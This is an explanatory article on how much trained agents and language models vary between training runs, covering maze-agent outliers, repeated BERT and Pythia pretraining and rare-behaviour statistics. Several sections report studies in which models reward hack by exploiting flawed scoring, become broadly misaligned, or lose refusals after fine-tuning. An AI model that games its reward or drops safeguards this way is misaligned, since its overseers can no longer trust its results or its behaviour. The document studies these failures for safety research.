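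The researchers also sorted the agents by quantities derived from the original measurements, which gave them more chances to find something odd. The 22 measurements form 231 pairs, so just taking the difference within each pair for every agent would produce another 118,000 numbers.

The figure of 30 is only a rough guide, because the maze data are not normally distributed. Suppose half the agents reach one object 20% of the time and the other half reach it 80% of the time. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is 30 points, so the three-standard-deviation limits are −40% and 140%. No agent could fall outside them, not even one at 50%, which would behave like no other agent. For mean episode length, the rule could instead flag many more than 0.27% of agents, because most take about four steps but those that get lost may take 100 or more.

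A better approach is to measure how far an agent is from its nearest neighbours or from the closest cluster. Many outlier-detection programs do something like this, but they still rank the agents, so one will always come out as the strangest.

An extreme value can come from noise in the test or from ordinary variation between seeds. In the second case, the agent does have an extreme preference, but that preference is at the end of a continuous range and doesn't make it a different kind of agent.

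Agent-6406's circular preference among cyan, yellow and purple looks like test noise, because all three preferences were within five percentage points of an even split. If an agent has no preference among three colours, each of the three comparisons is effectively a coin toss. Two of the eight possible patterns are circular, so a quarter of such agents would appear to have circular preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek view the pattern the same way.

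A direct check would be to test Agent-6406 on 10,000 fresh levels for each pair of colours, which would reduce the standard error from 1.6 to 0.5 points. At four steps per episode, this would take 120,000 steps, about 1% of a 10-million-step training run. Each maze should appear twice, with the two lines swapped the second time, because the positions of the objects could otherwise favour one colour slightly.

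Test noise can't explain the result for Agent-439, the one highly capable agent that strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line. If it had no preference, choosing the line 20% of the time would be 19 standard errors from the true value, which is implausible even after examining 11,264 numbers. It is harder to judge whether Agent-439 is a different kind of agent. If the next most extreme capable agents chose the line 30% and 35% of the time, Agent-439 would be at the end of a range, and its apparent uniqueness would depend on where the researchers drew the cut-off.

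An outlier is more convincing when one explanation accounts for two unusual results than when it rests on a single extreme number. Agent-1278 had a very high preference for blue lines and lost its ability to navigate when it had to choose between a red line and a green one. Relying on the blue channel would explain both results, because red and green lines on a black background are invisible in that channel. Agent-410 also preferred blue lines but navigated well with red and green ones, so the same explanation doesn't fully fit it.

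### From an odd agent to a frequency

The search through 512 agents produces candidates. To measure how often a candidate's behaviour occurs, a researcher first has to define it so that a program could check any agent for it. For Agent-439, the definition might be that the agent reaches the white gem before the yellow line in at least 80% of episodes and takes fewer than ten steps on average. The definition should describe the behaviour that matters, not the exact numbers this agent produced, because a rule that required a preference between 83% and 85% could make almost any agent look unique.

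The researcher then tests the same agent on new levels to rule out a false alarm. An agent that still meets the definition has the behaviour, but this test doesn't measure how many other runs would produce it.

Finally, the researchers train a new batch of agents from fresh seeds and count how many fit the definition. The original 512 runs can't provide an unbiased count, because the researchers wrote the definition after seeing an agent that fits it, so those runs were certain to include at least one case, while the new batch may include none.

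Suppose the new batch also has 512 agents, and two of them meet the definition. The estimated frequency is then 0.4%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.05% to 1.4%. If no agents meet it, that doesn't show the first sighting was a mistake, because a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 500 runs would be absent from 36% of such batches. The retested agent would still be proof that the recipe can produce the behaviour.

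A laboratory that can't afford a second batch can split the first one before looking at it. It could search 256 agents for odd behaviour, then count how often that behaviour occurs in the other 256. The search would have a 92% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, so splitting is reasonable for uncommon behaviours. It is poor for very rare ones, because the chance falls to 40% for a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 500 runs.

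Testing several behaviours at once requires another correction. If a laboratory compares two identical recipes on 11 independent behaviours, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 43% chance that at least one behaviour will appear to differ. The Flowers Team recommends correcting for this, and the simplest way is to divide 5% by 11, so each comparison needs a p-value below about 0.0045.

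### The chance of a new kind of oddity

Researchers may also want to know how likely the next run is to do something that none of the earlier runs did. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers this without requiring a list of everything that could happen. It assigns each run to a type and uses only the number of types that have appeared exactly once, N₁:

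chance that the next of n + 1 runs is a new type ≈ N₁/n

The share of the 512 agents whose type appears only once estimates the chance that one more run would produce a new type. Any one agent can be treated as the extra run after the other 511, and its type would be new if none of those 511 shared it.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let pⱼ be the probability that a run produces type j. The chance that type j is missing from n runs is (1 − pⱼ)^n, so the average chance that the next run is a new type is

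Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^n

The expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, is

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(n − 1)

These differ by only one power of (1 − pⱼ), which hardly matters when n is large.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's published list contains seven agents from the 512 that can count as single cases, each with a behaviour seen only once: Agents 439, 410, 1278, 2505, 2875, 9510 and 9986. Agents 56 and 3824 share a behaviour, so they form one type seen twice. The count excludes Agent-6406, which is probably an artefact, and two listed agents that came from other recipes. If all the remaining agents are treated as common types, the estimated chance that a further run shows a kind of oddity not seen in the first 512 is 7/512, or 1.4% (about one run in 73). The exact interval for seven cases in 512, 0.5% to 2.8%, gives a rough idea of the uncertainty.

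The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type, and the researchers defined the types after looking at the agents. Agents 410 and 1278 both strongly preferred blue lines. Putting them in one type would leave five single cases and an estimate of 1.0%. Neither Agent 2505 nor Agent 9986 had a colour preference, although only Agent 2505 was highly capable in every test. Merging these two as well would leave three single cases and an estimate of 0.6%. If every small difference in preference made a new type, all 512 agents would be single cases and the estimate would be 100%.

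A stricter version would fix the types in advance. A researcher could class each preference as low, middle or high, and each mean episode length as capable or incapable, then treat each combination as a type. The estimate would still cover only behaviours that the 11 tests can reveal. For example, an agent that acts normally in all of them but strangely on a grey background would count as ordinary.

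If a recipe can produce many kinds of oddity, each kind may be very rare while odd agents as a group are fairly common. Agent-439's preference appeared in one of the 512 runs (0.2%), but nine agents were odd in some way, counting the pair and the seven single cases. That is 1.8% of the runs, with an exact interval of 0.8% to 3.3%.

Of those nine odd agents, seven had no counterpart among the other 511. If the published types are reasonable, this suggests that about seven in nine future odd agents would show behaviour that isn't on the list. A laboratory that checked new agents only for the listed behaviours would miss most of the odd ones. It would do better to give each new agent the full set of tests and compare the results with those of the whole population.

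## What is known for language models, where repeated training is expensive

Researchers can compare a maze agent that behaves strangely with 511 others trained using the same recipe. They usually can't do this for a large language model, because the developer trained it only once.

Developers train a language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, usually takes most of the computing. The model starts from random weights and learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers and often reinforcement learning. Each stage involves its own random choices, so "training the model again" can mean repeating every stage or only the last and least expensive one.

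### Studies that repeated pretraining

By 2021, thousands of papers had studied BERT, an early Google language model, mostly through a few released copies. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, varying the initial weights and the order of the training text. Each run took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or about 1,728 TPU-hours.

One of their tests measured gender bias. They trained a small classifier on top of each BERT to decide whom a pronoun refers to, then tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the classifier's preference for male or female pronouns and the gender balance of each job in US labour statistics. The average score was 0.42, but individual pretraining runs ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Accuracy on the same sentences hardly varied, at 62.6% with a spread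 of 1.2 points. The researchers trained five classifiers on each BERT and found that classifier training explained some of the variation in bias, but the pretraining seed also made a large contribution.

A researcher with only one of these models could have reported almost no gender bias or a strong bias. Sellam and colleagues also used the 25 runs to test a remedy, training each model a little further on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average bias score fell by 0.16 (p = 0.001). They compared each altered model with its own original, so the large differences between pretraining runs mostly cancelled out.

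They then pretrained another 25 models on the altered text from the beginning. These scored 0.19 on average, compared with 0.26 for the models that received the altered text only at the end. To test this difference, they repeatedly resampled both the pretraining runs and the 60 occupations, and got a p-value of 0.132. Resampling only the runs would have given 0.005, which looks like strong evidence. More pretraining runs could not have removed the error from using so few occupations, because all the models were tested on the same ones.

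A more recent set of repeats uses models closer in design to current chatbots. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They conclude that pretraining is largely stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and improved at similar points in training.

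Similar accuracy still left room for disagreement about individual questions. The researchers compared answers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Models trained with different seeds ended with an agreement of about κ = 0.5. On a test with four options, where chance agreement is around 25%, this means two models choose the same answer to about 62% of questions. Their gender-bias scores also varied considerably, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect this reflects small and unreliable bias tests more than real differences between the models.

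Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and they finished with unusually low accuracy. The researchers flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, which can easily happen to an ordinary run by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation here because no other run had loss spikes.

Two outliers in ten runs give a frequency of 20% at that size, with an exact 95% interval of 2.5% to 56%. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier. If size made no difference, both outliers would fall in the largest group only 3.7% of the time. That is weak evidence that the failure becomes more common with size, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results.

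The outliers also help test whether researchers could stop uninteresting runs early. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each saved copy of a model with statistics about its weights and sorted the copies into five states. The two outliers left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy fell. But predicting final accuracy from the sequence required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and stopping a run then would save only 16% of its computing.

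The detection formula implies that a behaviour must occur in at least 11% of runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 25 runs, and in at least 26% to have the same chance in ten. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 500 runs has a 5% chance of appearing in 25 runs and a 2% chance in ten. Raising that chance to 95% for BERT, which is tiny by current standards, would take about 2.6 million TPU-hours, 60 times as much as the original 25 runs.

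Larger models have not been retrained more times than this. *PolyPythias* mentions a set of ten unreleased models with 7 billion weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. One common benchmark and the models' average error in predicting Wikipedia text were relatively stable, so a developer who tracked only those would have missed most of the variation.

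### Repeating only part of the training

The most common substitute is to start from one base model and repeat only the fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar kinds of sentence, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. An example is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second doesn't follow from the first.

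The copies learned different ways of doing the task. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), one group used sentence structure with some success, while the other mostly compared the words in the two sentences and failed badly when both sentences contained the same words. Later work found that the two groups also lie in separate valleys of the loss surface. The copies differed only in the random weights of a new output layer and the order of the fine-tuning examples, so fairly little randomness late in training could change which method a copy learned.

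Repeating only the fine-tuning leaves out all the randomness of pretraining. Suppose that a behaviour's variance across complete runs has two parts, σ_p² from differences between base models and σ_f² from differences between fine-tuned copies of the same base model. Two copies of one base model then have a correlation of

ρ = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_f²)

The formula for related maze agents, with every fine-tuned copy in one group, implies that any number of copies estimates the recipe's average behaviour no more precisely than 1/ρ complete runs would. If half the variance comes from pretraining, 100 copies are equivalent to just under two complete runs, and a million copies would still be equivalent to no more than two.

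The size of ρ depends on the behaviour. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 models and found that the prompts a model fails to refuse depend more on its pretraining run than on its post-training seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, in models fine-tuned with three seeds. Bias scores varied moderately across seeds, more than scores on a general knowledge exam, but averaging over the seeds largely recovered the original fine-tuned model's pattern of biases. If a bias comes mainly from the base model, repeating only the fine-tuning will give misleadingly similar results even when another pretraining run would have produced a different bias.

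Another substitute is to erase part of a pretrained model and train it again. Zhao and colleagues did this by resetting the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random weights. When exam questions made up 10% of the new training data, the 80 restarts formed two clusters in both exam accuracy and loss. One cluster scored close to 0% on the exam questions, and the other scored at or above the 25% that guessing would achieve.

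A score of 0% on a test with four options means that a model isn't giving answers in the expected form. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model learned the format, although some models in the upper cluster also recovered some knowledge. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 restarts scored at about chance or better.

The restarts share the layers that the researchers didn't erase, including what those layers learned in the original pretraining. They therefore show how reliably this particular model relearns a skill. A different pretraining run might have left lower layers that made relearning easier or harder, and more restarts of this model wouldn't show that difference.

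Researchers can repeat all of training, including pretraining, with small models, but a small model may be unable to learn the behaviour at all. *PolyPythias* gives some support for extrapolating from small models to larger ones. Measures of how the models represent grammar and meaning changed in similar ways during training at all five sizes, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The researchers also used states defined on smaller models to explain the final accuracy of the ten largest ones. This worked for every smaller size except 14 million weights. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method fitted ten scores using counts of five states, and two very low scores accounted for most of the variation. None of the smaller models failed like the two low-scoring ones, so a laboratory that had trained only smaller models would not have known to look for that failure.

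| Substitute | Runs of one recipe | What differed between runs | What the runs shared | Lowest frequency with a 95% chance of a sighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tuning (McCoy and colleagues) | 100 | New output layer, order of fine-tuning data | One pretrained BERT | 3.0% |
| Partly erased model (Zhao and colleagues) | 80 | Last attention layer and output layer | The other pretrained layers | 3.7% |
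| Small models (van der Wal and colleagues) | 10 | All initial weights, order of pretraining data | No trained weights | 26% |

For the first two substitutes, the frequency in the last column applies only to models that start from the same pretrained weights.

### Differences that matter for safety

Developers often fine-tune released models, which can make them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets from which earlier researchers had removed anything about safety. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each copy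 440 unsafe requests and used another language model to judge how many the copy fulfilled.

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score after four passes was 0.73 for one seed and 0.82 for another. Some of this gap could be due to chance, because the models' words were sampled at random. With 440 requests, this random sampling gives each score a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points, and the scores of five equally harmful models would typically span less than 5 points. The observed 9-point span suggests a real difference between seeds, although Fraser and colleagues picked it as the largest of many. When they made the models always choose the most probable word, any remaining difference came from the training seed.

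Five seeds were enough to show that this kind of fine-tuning usually makes these models less safe, but too few to compare two remedies that differ by a few points or to find the occasional run that loses almost all its refusals.

Reinforcement learning has produced larger differences. It can lead a model to reward hack, which means to earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a reproduction done at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether the same happens in openly available models.

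In one version of the experiment, researchers gave four models background documents about reward hacking, then ran the reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. Olmo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, learned to exploit the scoring in both runs. On one test of misaligned behaviour, the model from the first run misbehaved in 65% of cases and the model from the second in 39%. The second model did worse on other tests, so which of the two was more misaligned depends on the test.

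Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different prompt during reinforcement learning, and the two Olmo-7B runs scored 44% and 71% on the same test. Someone who had trained only the seed 1 runs would have seen the rate fall from 65% to 44% and might have credited the new prompt with an improvement. With only the seed 2 runs, they would have seen it rise from 39% to 71%. The average rose from 52% to 57.5%, but two runs per prompt are too few to show much about the prompt's effect.

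The two seeds in each version varied only the reinforcement learning, so they don't measure the effect of repeating earlier training stages. The researchers also chose most of the saved copies by hand, each from shortly after reward hacking peaked, so part of the gap between runs could come from the moment they chose.

Emergent misalignment can also follow ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested this in 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, using several seeds. Only two of the 12 became misaligned consistently across seeds. That fraction doesn't measure how likely a new run of any one model is to become misaligned. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the training task, so two studies of the same recipe could report different frequencies if they stopped training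 at different points.

### Predicting when reward hacking begins

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran the largest of these experiments by number of runs. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights on coding problems whose scoring had a known flaw, and recorded the onset of reward hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit the flaw. The full collection has 325 runs over 33 recipes and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

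For their main test, they ran each of eight recipes ten times with the larger model. To measure how much the onset differed between runs of the same recipe, they split each set of ten into two halves at random and used the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other. They repeated this 100 times. The prediction was wrong by 23.5% on average, and by 45% for one recipe.

Their alternative is a simulator that learns from earlier runs. For every training problem, it stores the probability of three outcomes, namely a correct answer, an exploit or anything else. At each simulated step it draws some attempts from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the rule is

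S(t + 1) ∝ α(B)·S(t) + β(B)

Here S(t) is the set of probabilities at step t and B is the batch of simulated attempts. The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies that the model already has, while β adds tendencies that spread from other problems. The researchers fitted these quantities to ten runs of the smaller model, then simulated each recipe for the larger model 100 times.

The simulator's error in the median onset was 11.3%, less than half the error from five real runs, partly because a median of five runs is noisy. The simulator did much less well on unusually early onsets. For the point by which 20% of runs have reached onset, its average error score was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for five real runs. Rare outcomes lie even further from the median, and a simulator fitted to ten runs has little information about them. It also can't produce behaviour outside its three categories.

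The ten repeats also leave out one source of randomness, the order of the training problems. Deng and colleagues treat that order as part of the recipe, so all ten runs of a recipe used the same order. Two of their eight recipes differ only in this random order. The spread of onsets could be wider if the order changed with every run.

A run of the larger model took about 49 GPU-hours. Looking for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would take 299 runs, or about 14,700 GPU-hours for one recipe. That is more than the whole collection used.

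### Whether larger models vary less

Some results suggest that the problem shrinks as models grow. With 10% exam questions, the restarts of Qwen2.5-0.5B split into two clusters, but Zhao and colleagues found that all 80 restarts of a model three times the size performed at about the level of guessing or better. One reason to expect this is that the variance in whether a run acquires a skill is p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that acquire it. This variance is largest when half the runs succeed and falls towards zero as p approaches 1.

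Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar trend in the models' predictions. They compared the probabilities that models from different seeds give to the next token. If one model gives token x the probability P(x) and another gives it Q(x), the difference between them is

Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

averaged over many passages of text. It is zero when the models make identical predictions. Early in training the models grew more alike, and then they diverged sharply. Larger models slowly became more alike again, while smaller ones never did.

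Each result has limits. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement. The larger model also formed two clusters when the data contained fewer exam questions. 80 successes out of 80 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.7%.

The average difference in predictions can be small even when two models disagree sharply in rare cases. Suppose they agree perfectly except in one passage out of 10,000, where one model gives a harmful word a 99% probability and the other gives it 1%. The formula gives 4.5 for that passage but only 0.00045 on average. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that predictions of common words and of grammatical words such as "the" converged faster and more reliably than those of rarer words and words that carry content.

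Larger models don't always vary less between training runs, even in ordinary accuracy. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 points for the larger. After removing the variation due to luck with particular test questions, he estimates standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the larger model's true quality varied about ten times as much.

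The more basic objection is that training can reliably produce capable models that still differ in their goals or habits. The 100 BERTs were almost equally good at their task, yet some had learned a shortcut. Both Olmo-7B runs learned to exploit the scoring, but then misbehaved elsewhere at very different rates. In the grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, larger networks followed a rule more consistently, but the seed could still change which rule they followed.

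A run that fails to learn a skill has a higher loss, so training keeps pushing it towards success, and a larger model has more ways to succeed. But if two goals fit the training data equally well, neither has a higher loss, so extra capacity doesn't make training more likely to produce the intended one. Larger models could still converge on the same goal if they share a strong tendency towards one kind of solution, which is the remedy McCoy and colleagues suggest for their BERTs. However, they might all converge on the wrong goal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment, and in that case more consistent behaviour would be worse.

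More varied data could also reduce the variation, by including examples that only the intended goal fits. Current evidence supports the claim that capabilities become more reliable with size, at least over the small sizes that researchers have tested repeatedly. None of these studies trained many copies of a large model from scratch and measured whether their goals and habits converge. A direct test would be to train perhaps 100 copies at each of several sizes on a task with two equally good solutions, and record how well each copy does the task and which solution it learned.

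### What a developer with one large run can claim

A developer who has trained one large model can make strong claims about that model. If the model shows a behaviour, the training recipe can produce it. With enough test questions, the developer can also estimate how often the model gives a bad answer, including answers too rare to appear in an ordinary test. This is the evidence that matters for many decisions, because customers will use only this model.

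A developer who trains a model only once can say almost nothing about how often the recipe produces a model with a given behaviour. If the run doesn't show the behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency is 95%. If the run does show it, the corresponding lower limit is 5%, so the behaviour might develop in nearly every run or in only one in twenty.

This matters even to someone who will never train the model again, because tests can miss things. The across-run frequency p is the chance that the model has a behaviour before anyone tests it. If the tests detect a share s of real cases and raise no false alarms, the chance that a model has the behaviour after passing them is

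p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose the tests catch 90% of cases. If the behaviour develops in 1 run in 500, a model that passes has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of having it. If it develops in 30% of runs, the chance is about 4%. A developer can't tell from one training run which of these two rates is closer to the truth.

A single run also makes it hard to explain why a new model differs from the previous one. Suppose a developer changes the pretraining data and the next model's bias score drops from 0.6 to 0.3. Two of the 25 BERTs trained with the same recipe could differ by that much. A change made after pretraining is easier to assess, because the developer can put one base model through both versions of post-training, several times each. This removes differences between base models from the comparison, as when Sellam and colleagues altered each BERT to reduce its bias and compared it with its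 original. The result still applies only to that base model. In their experiment the remedy reduced bias in most of the 25 models, so a developer's only model could be one of the exceptions.

Repeated post-training can also give an upper bound on how often a behaviour develops from one base model. If a developer post-trains that model 299 times and never sees the behaviour, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of post-training runs from it would produce the behaviour. To apply this bound to the next base model, the developer would need evidence that pretraining has little influence on the behaviour. The results on refusals and gender bias suggest that pretraining often has a large influence.

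A developer who has saved copies of the model during pretraining can also branch from one of them to test whether a behaviour was already settled by then. Restarting from a copy saved 90% of the way through, with the remaining data in a new order, takes a tenth of the compute of a full run, so ten branches take as much as training one more model. Even if all ten behave alike, a run with different initial weights could still behave differently.
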